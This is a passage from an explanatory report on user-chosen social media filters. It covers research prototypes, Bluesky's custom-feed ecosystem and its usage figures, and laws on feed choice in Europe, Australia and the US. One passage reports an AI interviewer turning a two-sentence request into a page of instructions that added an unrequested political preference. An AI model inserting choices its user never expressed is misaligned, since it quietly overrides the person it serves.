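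4. Ranking: the system orders the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user picks.

Those three measures have no common scale, so Bonsai ranks posts on each one and combines the ranks instead of the scores. A post gets points for ranking high in each list, and the user's settings determine how much each list counts. The same method could merge rankings from different providers.

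Bonsai measures a post's popularity by adding its likes, three times its reposts and twice its replies. Without reposts, an insult with 10 likes and 50 replies scores 110, while a council report with 60 likes and 5 replies scores 70. A user who wants to avoid engagement ranking could therefore bring back some of it by choosing the "Trending" setting.

Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. They found relevant posts and avoided unwanted ones, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it. Separate raters compared a sample of posts with the users' instructions and judged that 70% were relevant or better and 7% should have been excluded.

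*Social Media Feed Elicitation* addresses people's tendency to leave things out when they describe a feed. Four hundred people each wrote a short description. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and qualities such as tone. The other half got written advice to think about the same things and tried again. Everyone then compared the feeds that resulted from their first and second attempts. Both feeds were drawn from 20,000 stored Bluesky posts.

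Among people who had the interview, 48% preferred the second feed, 29% preferred the first and 23% were neutral. Among those who got only written advice, preferences split almost evenly, so the near-even result mentioned earlier seems to describe people who had no interview. Practice doesn't explain the difference, since both groups got a second try.

The interview can also add preferences that people never expressed. One participant asked, in two sentences, for unbiased and well-sourced news. The resulting instructions filled most of a page and, among other things, penalised posts urging readers to contact their representatives. The participant may have wanted that, but it is a political choice that would be easy to miss in so much text.

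Descriptions also go out of date, and Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Compass* that most people forget to revise them. Compass leaves YouTube's ranking in place and adds the user's own rules, such as "see more scientific facts" or "avoid video games". When it cannot tell whether a video fits a rule, it asks the user a brief question during viewing. If fewer than 6% of the videos over two days match a subject the user wants, it opens a background tab and simulates watching and liking suitable videos, so that YouTube will recommend more of them. If that fails, it inserts one directly.

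Fifteen people tried it in up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight used the full version, and seven used one that changed the feed only when they wrote a rule or pressed a button.

| | Full version | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos on subjects the user wanted | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing rules, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

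The seven people with the manual version changed an existing rule only once in total, and one of them forgot the extension was there. The full version was not significantly better at keeping out unwanted videos. The groups were tiny and came from one university, but how rarely people changed rules fits the MovieLens finding that most people leave settings alone.

If millions of people pretended to like videos, their false likes could distort the popularity counts and predictions that everyone else's filters use. The platform would also have good reason to block the false likes.

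Alexandria, Bonsai and Compass all relied on OpenAI's models. Feeds with different descriptions may still contain the same mistakes if one model interprets them all. If that model mistakes sarcasm for hostility, sarcastic posts will rank lower in every feed whose user asked for less hostility.

### Keller's four problems

Daphne Keller raised the four problems in *The Future of Platform Power*, her response to the Stanford plan. In 2024 she and Fukuyama both contributed to the report edited by Hogg and DiResta, which has at least a partial answer to each problem.

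The technical problem is smaller if a provider doesn't try to rank every post. Sorting the 20,000 stored posts in the feed-elicitation study took up to five minutes per feed, and X receives 25,000 times as many in a day. Bonsai instead starts with chosen sources and takes at most 100 posts from each. With twenty sources, it has at most 2,000 posts to score, about as many as X's own program ranks. It misses good posts from sources nobody thought to include, but shared indexes can help find those. Labelers also have less to check because they can limit themselves to posts that a feed has already selected.

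Finding revenue for filter providers is harder. Hogg and colleagues consider subscriptions, donations, grants, a share of the platform's advertising income, and platforms selling outside filters as a premium product. They also warn that providers competing for users could copy the most addictive features of today's platforms. How a provider's pay is calculated may therefore matter as much as where the money comes from. In the earlier example of a feed made more compulsive, a provider paid for each advertisement seen could earn 80% more while leaving its users worse off. A provider paid a flat monthly sum per user would earn nothing extra, though it might be tempted to sign people up and then neglect them.

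Someone also has to do the curation, and much of it is tedious. On Bluesky, volunteer labelers have struggled with the number of requests, and some teams have broken up over disagreements. The best answer is to avoid duplicate work by having the platform keep removing spam and illegal posts for everyone, so that filter providers handle only what people disagree about.

Providers could share more of the work with Alexandria's method, because its ratings describe the post and its weights describe the user. One set of ratings can therefore serve everyone who sees that post, although any errors in the ratings would be shared too. With Bonsai's personal descriptions, a model may have to read the same post once for each user. These descriptions are more precise than ready-made values but cost more to run.

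Friends' privacy is the most awkward of the four. Many Facebook posts are visible only to friends, and a user who installs a filter cannot consent for those friends. Providers could leave out private posts, but that would remove much of what people come to Facebook for. A sandbox is the best technical answer because the provider's program could rank a friend's post without the provider seeing it. Otherwise, a few closely supervised companies could hold the sensitive data and pass on only what a ranking program needs. Independent auditors could check those companies, as they already do in some other parts of the internet.

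Bluesky mostly avoids this problem because its posts are public, but the token in each request lets the feed's operator see who is reading and when. That could matter for a feed about addiction or abortion, though it hardly does for one about gardening. Feed servers could do without the token when they show everyone the same posts.

### A minimal design

A large platform could begin without a sandbox by copying Bluesky's exchange and using it only for public posts. The platform would store the posts, remove illegal ones and give providers a way to search the rest. A provider would gather perhaps 2,000 candidate posts, rank them and return a list of identifiers. The platform would replace the identifiers with the posts, apply the user's chosen labels and mix in private posts from friends, newest first, in a proportion the user sets.

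Each person would have one ranking provider, which puts off the problem of merging rankings, and as many labelers as they liked. New users would choose from a short list in random order, with a link to a longer directory. Existing users would see the same list once. If somebody skipped the choice, or a provider failed to respond within a second or so, the app would show a chronological feed. The platform would pay providers a flat monthly amount per active user out of its advertising income, which it probably wouldn't do unless a law required it.

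This design has considerable drawbacks. No provider could rank a friend's bad news above a politician's speech, because the friend's post would never reach it. Providers would also start with no record of what each person had read, and would have to rely on descriptions, public follows and whatever users chose to share. The Colorado simulations suggest that specialist feeds can work without imported histories. A general feed would probably be worse than the platform's own at first, and many people would switch back. The chronological fallback also has faults, including the extra untrustworthy content that appeared on Facebook in 2020.

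The platform could still hide posts through its search tool, since a post that the search never returns is as lost as one that X never sends to a browser. Auditors could test for this by publishing ordinary posts on many subjects and checking whether providers can find them. Somebody would also have to approve providers. An independent body that checked only security and privacy would have less room to exclude a filter for its politics than the platform or a ministry would.

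Sharing a search tool, a set of ratings and a language model makes small providers affordable, but it also makes their mistakes more alike, which weakens the protection of having many filters. A second index, run by another company with a different model, would be one of the most expensive additions to the design, but it would probably protect people better than another twenty providers that all depended on the first index.

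## What happened when Bluesky opened its feeds to anyone?

Bluesky has let anyone write a custom feed since 2023, making it the best test so far of whether outsiders will build filters and people will use them. The main evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. In January 2026 they also collected data on 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators. Many people made feeds, but few feeds found an audience, and most of the creators were unpaid.

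### How many people use the feeds?

Bluesky's public data do not show who has opened or pinned a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had liked it.

| Likes | Number of feeds | Share of feeds with a like | Share of all feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39,233 | – | 44.4% |
| 1–10 | 37,801 | 77.0% | 42.8% |
| 11–100 | 9,908 | 20.2% | 11.2% |
| 101–1,000 | 1,239 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 121 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

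Zhou and colleagues report a median of 3 "subscribers" per feed, with 77.0% of feeds having between 1 and 10, but both figures exclude feeds that nobody had liked. With those included, the median is probably 1. They also report 1,319,921 "unique subscribers" in total. Dividing that by the 49,069 feeds with at least one like gives 26.9, which equals their average number of likes per feed. The total therefore seems to count likes rather than people, so someone who liked ten feeds would be counted ten times.

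Most likes go to a minority of feeds. Half of the liked feeds have three likes or fewer, so the feeds with one to ten likes together have at most about 206,000 likes, or 16% of the total.

Likes are a weak measure of use. A person can read a feed every day without liking it, or like it once and never come back. The most liked custom feed, For You, has over 50,000 likes, but about 72,000 people open it each day. At the other extreme, 24.4% of all feeds returned no posts when the researchers checked.

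Zhou and colleagues also looked for people who had liked both a feed and one of its recent posts, and found none for 78.8% of feeds. That figure includes feeds with no likes, which could not have had any such people. Among feeds with at least one like, the figure was about 62%. This method also misses people who read feeds without liking anything.

Other measurements suggest wider but lighter use. Graze's *Better, Together* (2026) reports that feeds made with its tool sent 41 billion posts to 12 million people in 21 months. That averages about five posts per person per day, so many of the 12 million may have opened a feed only once or twice.

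Nobody seems to have measured what share of reading on Bluesky happens in custom feeds. The nearest substitute comes from *Serving the For You feed*, by Spacecowboy, the hobbyist who runs that feed. About a million people like something on Bluesky each day, and For You's daily users equal about 7% of that number. Adding the 60,000 or so who use MySky, the feed with adjustable sliders, makes it about 13%. Both percentages are probably too high as shares of all daily users, because many people read without liking anything and some use both feeds. They also leave out thousands of smaller feeds.

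### What did people build?

Most feeds are simple. Of the 24 creators interviewed, 23 relied on keywords, sometimes with a list of accounts. A gardening feed, for example, might collect every post with a certain hashtag. Some creators didn't quite understand why the search patterns they had written worked, and one avoided changing theirs for that reason.

Zhou and colleagues divide the feed creators into two groups. Some mainly want to deliver information, such as one whose feed links to journalism from paywalled publishers, and they tend to set up a rule and leave it alone. Others want to bring people together. One compared the job to that of a librarian who keeps the room tidy and asks people not to shout. Another built an art feed that shows only artists with few followers. A board-game feed picks up posts from people who have never heard of it, and its regulars then welcome them.

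Twenty of the 24 creators belonged to the community-building group, but the 24 were not typical of feed creators. Nineteen of them ran feeds with at least 100 likes, and only about 1.5% of all feeds have that many.

In the full set of feeds, 67.5% contained no recent post by their creator. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that most creators aim to inform. The evidence for this is weak, because the figure includes feeds with no posts at all. Without them it falls to about 57%, and an abandoned feed is still hard to tell from one its creator is happy to leave running. Posts in feeds where the creator takes part get a median of about 12 likes, reposts and replies, compared with 1.6 in other feeds. The creators' work may explain some of this difference, but creators may also keep posting in feeds that were already lively.

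A specialised feed can still be useful with a small audience. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a personalised feed of posts about academic research. People kept using it, and it led them to interact with such posts more often. The feed also let researchers run experiments on a working feed without a platform's cooperation, which outsiders have rarely been able to do on Facebook or X.

### Do the feeds have different objectives?

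The portfolio argument depends on filters making different mistakes. A hundred thousand feeds may not provide much of that variety, since only 15.1% of those in the study ordered posts by anything other than time. A gardening feed and a chess feed are equally easy to fill with spam if both show every matching post, newest first.

For You has an objective in the usual sense. It uses a form of collaborative filtering, finding people who liked the same posts as the user and showing what else they have liked. According to For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*, it uses only likes and reposts, and ignores whom the user follows. Fifty angry replies to an insult would therefore not raise its position in the feed, although they would on X. But likes are also a form of engagement, so a clever insult that people like could still rise.

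Zhou and colleagues see For You's success as a sign that the most popular feeds still reproduce the personalised algorithms of centralised platforms. They are right about the design, but users now have more control. They can look up which of their likes brought them a post, and they can drop the feed without losing their friends. They still have to trust Spacecowboy, who has not published the code. Graze and another group, Eurosky, have released open-source feeds inspired by For You, which would give users an alternative if it closed, but copies of a successful feed add little variety.

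Jonathan Stray explains in AT Protocol's *MySky* that the MySky feed, previously called GreenEarth, gives equal weight by default to predicted engagement and to how constructive a post is. Constructive posts show qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. MySky's audience shows that this kind of feed can attract people who are free to ignore it, but not how many came for the constructive posts or how many turned that setting down.

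This is far from an even spread. For a rough calculation, suppose a million people each used one filter, with 72,000 on For You, 60,000 on MySky and the rest all on a third. With a correlation of 0.2 between filters, the standard deviation in the earlier formula would fall only from 10 to 9.0, compared with 6.0 for five filters of equal size. Real users are less concentrated, since the rest do not all rely on one filter and many people switch between several feeds during the day.

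### What does Bluesky still control?

Bluesky has given up the exclusive right to rank posts but kept much of the related power. In 2024 its own servers held 98.9% of users' data. Its advantage in behavioural data may be shrinking. One feed creator told Zhou and colleagues that Bluesky had recently begun sending feed operators the same detailed data its own Discover feed uses, which the creator said made "real recommendation work" possible. But Bluesky decides how much to share, and a tool developer disliked the change because it lets more organisations see what each person does.

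Spacecowboy's account shows that a hobbyist can run the sort of experiment that platforms run, if the platform passes on users' responses. One version of For You received nearly four times as many "show less like this" responses as "show more" responses. In a test lasting more than a month, a change to the algorithm cut the "show less" responses by 5.2%.

Bluesky also decides how easily people can find a feed. It does not feature custom feeds prominently during sign-up, and seven of the 24 creators wanted more help getting their feeds discovered. One complained that the "Feeds" tab showed new users the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English and often about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages telling people that feeds existed. Low use is weak evidence that people don't want a choice, because many may not know they have one.

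Bluesky also lets outsiders moderate. Within two months of it opening its labelling system in 2024, community labelers were issuing most of the labels. That doesn't show how many people subscribed to them, and Bluesky's own moderation service still has the advantage of applying to everyone by default.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes separate labelers that Bluesky runs for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to meet those countries' legal demands. They apply to anyone who connects from those countries, and users cannot change the settings. Bluesky also does not list the possible labels in the usual public record. This is close to what Lessig feared from PICS.

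Users do a lot of filtering themselves by blocking accounts, often with lists that other users maintain. *Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a large scale. According to a summary by Queen Mary University of London, community blocking goes far beyond official moderation and affects the visibility of more than 90% of Bluesky's content, though a post hidden from one person can remain visible to everyone else. The blocked accounts tended to be popular, active, toxic and politically engaged, and being blocked had little effect on how much they posted.

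### Who runs the tools?

Twenty-one of the 24 creators used an outside tool to build their feeds, and most chose SkyFeed, Graze or Bluesky Feed Creator. SkyFeed alone hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024. If such a tool shuts down, thousands of feeds with different owners could stop working at once.

In March 2026 SkyFeed's developer wrote that the service was "struggling", and the next month Graze appealed for money on behalf of all three competitors. In August Flipboard, which makes news-reading apps, bought Graze. Dina (2026) reports in *Flipboard acquires Graze, the tool for building your own social algorithm* that Graze had a team of two and had raised $1 million the year before. Graze says its product will continue. The sale may well make Graze more stable, but thousands of feeds now depend on a company their creators did not choose.

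Feeds can also change without warning. One creator showed this by turning a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that somebody could quietly buy a popular feed and use it to push an agenda.

Publishing each feed's rule would make such changes easier to notice, and some tools already do this. But spammers could then read the keywords and add them to their posts. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest showing readers examples of what a feed includes and leaves out. A dishonest creator could pick flattering examples, so the tool would have to choose the examples itself.

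### Who pays?

The cost of running a feed varies widely. For You runs on a gaming computer in Spacecowboy's living room for about $30 a month, including $20 for electricity. Renting a similar server would cost $245. MySky's software continuously collects, analyses and indexes every post on the network, and Stray estimates that running all of it costs thousands of dollars a month. Other developers can send requests to MySky's system instead of running their own, which is much cheaper but makes their feeds depend on the same index.

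Toolmakers have a harder time covering their costs than the owner of a single feed. One developer in the study hosts thousands of feeds as a hobby. About 150 sponsors used to cover most of the server costs, and Bluesky once gave a $1,000 grant, which lasted a couple of months. Then the number of users rose sharply around the time of the American elections, and donations no longer covered the bills.

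Feed creators mostly spend time rather than money. Some ask readers for donations, but only to cover the fees for their tools. One tool, Bluesky Feed Creator, is free for basic use and charges for advanced features. After every 100 posts, it also inserts an advertisement for itself, which creators cannot remove.

Graze lets feed creators sell advertisements, and one of the largest news feeds on Bluesky earned between $2,000 and $3,000 from them in a year. Its creator approves each advertisement, keeps them to about 2% of posts and marks them with a hashtag that readers can mute. If the work took an hour a day, the income would be about $5.50 to $8.20 an hour, before the creator gives roughly half of it to other developers.

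Many feed creators objected to making a profit from other people's posts, especially artists' work. One pointed out that if a feed just matches a hashtag, anyone can copy it without the advertisements. This competition is good for readers, but it leaves little money for the people who answer complaints and remove spam. Creators could probably charge more for filters that are harder to copy, but those also tend to cost more to run.

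### Can AI make feeds easier to build?

In March 2026 Bluesky introduced Attie, a separate app in which people describe a feed in ordinary language and an AI system builds it. The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reports that Attie runs on Anthropic's Claude and that Jay Graber stepped down as Bluesky's chief executive to work on it. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* quotes one of the sample requests, for electronic music and experimental sound from people in the user's network.

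Before Attie, SkyFeed and Graze already let people build feeds without writing code, so The Next Web overstates the problem when it says that building a feed used to require coding. Attie could still help the creators who struggled with search patterns, and it might let them rank posts by something more interesting than a keyword.

Bluesky's own users received Attie coolly, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. In September it was still in beta testing, and people could not reach it from the main Bluesky app. By October it could also make quizzes, polls and small websites, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites*. Attie does not yet solve the problems that creators complained about most. A feed that takes one minute to make still needs readers, and the tool comes from the company that already controls the app.

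### Would it work on a larger platform?

Bluesky shows that outsiders can build personalised feeds and that tens of thousands of people will use them every day, but it is a poor guide to how many people would use them on Facebook or X. Some people joined Bluesky because they wanted more control, so users elsewhere may be less interested. But a platform that offered a choice of feeds at sign-up could get far more people to try one.

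Feeds could also earn more money on a larger platform. Seven percent of a million people is an audience for a hobbyist, but 7 percent of a billion is 70 million, which could support several companies with paid staff. Those companies would need more than a gaming computer. They would also need data from the platform. For You costs little to run partly because everyone's likes on Bluesky are public, and a large platform would have to open that kind of data to outsiders.

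Bluesky also provides little evidence about political division. Its users mostly share news from left-of-centre sources, so it doesn't show what happens when large, opposed political groups each choose their own filters.

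## What laws would user choice need?

Bluesky opened its feeds to outsiders voluntarily. Facebook, TikTok and X have less reason to, because ranking helps them keep people looking at advertisements, so user choice on those platforms probably depends on law. But "choice" can mean at least three legal rights:

- to switch personalised ranking off;
- to see how the ranking works and adjust it;
- to replace it with somebody else's filter.

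In the example of the insult and the council report, neither switching the ranking off nor adjusting the weights on clicks and replies would rank posts by "worth my time". To get that ranking, the user needs either a platform that offers it or the right to bring in a filter that does.

Most current law covers only the first two rights. The table includes the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's competition law for the biggest platforms.

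| Law | Switch ranking off | See and adjust it | Bring in an outside filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, on the largest platforms | An explanation, and a switch between any options the platform offers | No |
| China's 2022 rules | Yes | Users can delete the personal tags that guide recommendations | No |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Planned, through ministerial rules | None announced | None announced |
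| EU Digital Markets Act | No | No | Only access to the user's data |
| Utah's Digital Choice Act | No | No | Only access to the user's data and connections |

### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires all but small online platforms to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems, why some count more than others, and any options for changing them. It doesn't require platforms to offer such options. A platform that offers several must let users switch between them at any time, from the part of the app where the ranking appears.

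The article doesn't require platforms to publish weights either. X cut its weight on replies by more than half between 2023 and August 2026, and the article might not require it to revise its explanation after a change like that.

Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. EU privacy law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their interests. The alternative need not be chronological. According to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*, TikTok announced in 2023 that its non-personalised European feeds would show popular local and global videos.

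Platforms also don't have to tell Europeans about their right to opt out, as The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* points out. Regulators complained early on that opting out was not simple enough, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Australia proposes new rules for social media feeds*.

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but returned users to the personalised one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled that this was a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that undermines people's ability to make a free choice. It ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling easy to find and to keep a Dutch user's choice until the user changed it. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million,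 and said it would appeal.

The ruling came in preliminary proceedings and covered only the Netherlands, and the maximum penalty was less than half an hour of Meta's 2024 revenue. But the court identified that a right to switch off works only if the app keeps the user's choice. If the app resets the feed, people lose the advantage of choosing in advance, because they must choose again every time they open it, often when they are about to start scrolling.

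The case also showed that a campaign group can enforce the Digital Services Act in a national court without waiting for the European Commission. The Commission's early cases on Articles 27 and 38 concerned shopping sites. It opened proceedings against Temu in October 2024, partly over whether shoppers could easily choose recommendations not based on profiling. In June 2025 it made AliExpress's promises about recommender transparency legally binding. Its larger cases against social media companies have mostly concerned other duties, such as risk assessments.

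### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

Australia's government announced a stronger version of the right to switch off on 8 September 2026. In *My feed, My Way*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells say that social media platforms will have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. One option would include personalised recommendations, and the other would show the friends and creators a person follows. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from having social media accounts.

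This deals with two weaknesses of the European law, because platforms would have to tell people about the choice and, Wells promised, "respect that choice". People would also choose their default, which the MovieLens study suggests is the setting that matters most.

Parliament passed the plan on 25 November as part of the Digital Duty of Care Act, a wider law that makes online services responsible for reducing foreseeable harm. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) gives the votes as 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives. To get the law through the Senate, the government made a deal with the Greens that raised the maximum penalty from A$109.2 million to that amount or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The 5% is greater for companies with turnover above A$2.184 billion. The Greens also won users a right to sue companies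 for damages, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). This right may not help someone whose feed keeps resetting, since it would be hard to show how much harm the resets had done.

Australians don't have the new choice yet. As GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains, the Act lets the minister set rules for which services must offer it and how the controls must work, and the government is still consulting on those rules. The wider duty of care has a 12-month transition. Opposition leader Angus Taylor, who called the bill "a blank check for political censorship", has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

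The rules will have to settle several questions that could decide whether the plan works:

- What happens to people who ignore the notification? The Greens and some safety campaigners wanted recommendations to stay off until a user turned them on, as Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* reports. Wells rejected that and called the government's version "a neutral choice". If ignoring the question leaves the personalised feed in place, most people may well keep it.
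- How must the following feed order its posts? GeekRadar notes that the plan leaves this open. A platform could rank posts from followed accounts by predicted replies, and an insult from one of those accounts could still come first.
- Can a platform make the alternative unpleasant? At a press conference published by the Australian Government, a journalist said that Europeans who turned recommendations off lost access to instant messaging. Asked what would prevent this in Australia, Wells referred to the draft law and to cooperation with other governments, but named no specific safeguard.

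The definitions may need work too. Under the September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with a user's account. That surely includes whom the user follows. Read literally, the definition covers the following feed as well as the personalised one, so it isn't enough by itself to distinguish the two options.

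Four of the five experts whom Macquarie University asked thought the draft was strong enough to take on big technology companies. Brooke Nickel, a public health researcher quoted in Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026), said that more control over feeds could protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. That may be too hopeful, because someone who follows a seller of fake cures will still see the seller's posts, and chronological feeds increased untrustworthy content in the 2020 Facebook experiment.

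Others thought the draft too narrow. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, criticised its lack of attention to elections, media freedom and fundamental rights, which are central to the European law. The ADM+S Centre, a research centre on automated decision-making, called an off switch a sensible start but was more interested in how services such as Bluesky separate the network from ranking. With that separation, news organisations, universities and communities could each run a feed. Under Australia's plan, the platform would run both of the feeds on offer.

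### Rights to data are not yet rights to filters

Utah's Digital Choice Act comes closer to giving users a right to bring in an outside filter. The governor signed it in March 2025, with a start date of 1 July 2026. It requires social media companies to provide an interface, based on an open protocol, through which users can share their data with another service or let a third party use it. The data include a user's posts, connections and interactions, and sharing must be continuous, so users don't have to keep downloading new files. Companies face fines of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be small or very large depending on whether each affected user counts as a separate violation.

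A filter provider could use this to learn whom someone follows and what they have liked. But the Act doesn't require companies to share their ranking systems or what they have inferred about a user, and it doesn't require Facebook to show the provider's ranking inside Facebook. The provider would have to build a separate app and find a lawful way to fill it with other people's posts. The Act mainly helps people move between networks rather than change the filter on the one they already use.

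Europe's Digital Markets Act has a similar gap. It gives users, and third parties they authorise, free and continuous access to the data they provide or generate on designated services, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But its duty to connect with rival services covers only messaging, so a filter provider could learn a lot about a user's tastes without getting any posts to rank.

### Does American law protect people who build filters?

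A filter can also work without the platform's help, as the browser extensions described earlier do. Its maker then needs the protection from lawsuits that Section 230 gives the makers of some filtering tools. Subsection (c)(2)(B) protects anyone who gives others "the technical means to restrict access" to material that a provider or user considers objectionable. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit used it to protect Kaspersky, an antivirus company that had blocked another firm's advertising software. In 2019 the same court held that the subsection does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons.

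Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to find out whether the provision covers a social media tool. He planned a browser extension, Unfollow Everything 2.0, that would leave a user's Facebook feed almost empty by unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages, without unfriending anyone. In 2021 Meta had threatened Louis Barclay, the developer of an earlier version, with legal action and banned him from its platforms. So in May 2024, before releasing his version, Zuckerman asked a federal court in California to declare it lawful.

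The court dismissed the case that November because he had not built the tool, so the judge could not tell exactly what it would do. He could sue again once he had built it. The ruling left the legal question open, so developers have to build a tool, and perhaps risk a lawsuit, before a court will tell them whether the law protects them.

Even if Zuckerman were right, the provision would fit some filters much better than others, because Congress wrote it with blocking in mind. An extension that hides the insult restricts access to something its user finds objectionable. One that moves the council report to the top restricts other posts only in the sense that they move down, and one that inserts news articles adds material. The provision may therefore not cover the ranking that most supporters of middleware want.

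It also protects only against liability. Meta could still change its code so that an extension stops working, or suspend the accounts of people who use it.

### Contracts and computer-access law

Most large platforms' terms forbid unauthorised automated access. A user who installs a filter may therefore break a contract, and the filter's maker may be liable for encouraging it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is a more serious threat because it allows criminal penalties as well as civil claims. Power Ventures ran a site that let people see their accounts on several social networks in one place. Its users had given it permission to enter their Facebook accounts, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that the company had still broken the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. So a user's consent does not always make it legal for another company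 to enter that user's account.

Later cases narrowed the Act. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people do not violate it merely by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit found that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate it either, because no login protected them. But hiQ, the company that had collected them, then lost on some of LinkedIn's contract claims and agreed to a judgment of $500,000. Personal feeds are behind a login, so these cases help filter makers less than they help people who collect public pages.

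How a filter works should affect its legal risk. An extension that only rearranges posts already on the user's screen adds no load to the platform's servers. Alexandria scrolls ahead to make X send more posts, then passes them to another server. Compass simulates watching videos. A platform would probably have a stronger case against Alexandria or Compass than against simple reordering, though its contract might forbid all three.

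Legislators could remove much of this risk without forcing platforms to build anything. A law could make unenforceable any contract term that forbids users from installing a filter, and could treat the user's permission as sufficient under computer-access law, provided the filter met basic security and privacy standards. Such a law would need less supervision than the Stanford plan, whose new agency worried even Fukuyama, but it would do little for people who use phone apps.

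### Whose data would the filter receive?

Platforms have a selfish reason to be careful with outsiders, but also a good one. In the 2010s about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook that could also collect information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that data on up to 87 million people had reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, fined Facebook $5 billion over its privacy practices and ordered it to supervise outside apps more closely.

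Two years later Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with a browser extension that volunteers had installed. Facebook cited the order, but an FTC official replied that the order did not require this. A platform can thus have a real duty to protect privacy and also use it as an excuse in the same case. If the platform decides for itself when privacy justifies blocking access, it will tend to decide against competitors.

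The problem is more serious with a filter than with a quiz, because a filter mostly reads other people's posts. Somebody who shares bad news with 200 friends has agreed to let those friends see it, but if the friends use twenty different filters, up to twenty companies may receive it too. Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, the right to move one's data must not harm the rights of others, but companies and courts must work out what that means for a photograph of five people.

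Competition law tends to favour wide access to data and privacy law narrow access, and no rule can fully satisfy both. A reasonable compromise would open public posts first, and private posts only where the provider cannot see or keep them, as with the sandbox described earlier. The law should also bind whoever receives the data. It could forbid providers from selling posts or using them for advertising, and require providers to delete a post when its author does.

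### Would forced access survive a free-speech challenge?

In the United States, a platform ordered to allow outside filters would probably argue that the law interferes with its speech. The strength of that argument depends on what the law requires.

A requirement that platforms leave filter makers alone is the easiest to defend. A platform would keep its own feed and would not have to say anything it didn't want to, though it could no longer enforce part of its contract. A duty to share data, as in Utah, is somewhat riskier. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that creating and sharing information counts as speech, so a platform might object to being forced to share. But many ordinary laws require companies to give customers their own records, and transferring data between computers conveys no opinion about the posts.

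It is much harder to predict whether courts would uphold a duty to show an outside ranking inside the platform's own app. *Moody v. NetChoice* protects a platform's choices when it applies its own content standards, and the platform could argue that an outside ranking replaces those choices. But each user would have asked for the outside ranking, the app could label it with the provider's name, and the platform's own feed would still be available to everyone. The laws in *Moody*, by contrast, changed the platform's own selection for people who had not asked for any change.

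The best precedent for supporters is *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld, five to four, a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. The justices accepted that choosing channels is speech, but they allowed the law because Congress had acted to preserve free local television and fair competition, not to favour a point of view, and because cable companies controlled the only wire into many homes. A dominant social network has similar control over access to a person's friends, although installing another app is easier than getting a second cable connection.

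A middleware law's chances in court would depend heavily on its purpose. If legislators promoted it as a cure for liberal or conservative bias, a court could treat it like the Texas law, as an attempt to correct the balance of views. A law whose legislative record focused on competition and user control would have a better chance. The law should also let platforms remove posts that break their rules before any outside filter receives them, because forcing Facebook to carry posts it bans would bring back the problem in *Moody*.

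Courts could block even a law that gives users the right to see how a ranking works. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because this requirement probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A requirement to list ranking factors, like the one in Article 27, is easier to defend because such a list is more factual.

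Courts would probably uphold some form of protection for filter makers and some form of access to a user's own data, but they could either uphold or strike down compulsory display inside the app. Legislators who want all three would be wise to put them in separate provisions, so that a court can strike down compulsory display without striking down the other two.

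## What changes when an AI assistant does the filtering?

Suppose a resident wants to know what the town council did this week. A feed would show her the council report, the insult and other posts, and she could scroll down to see the ones ranked near the bottom. An AI assistant would search the web, read perhaps twenty pages and return one paragraph. If the assistant left out a vote to close a school, she couldn't tell from the paragraph that anything was missing.

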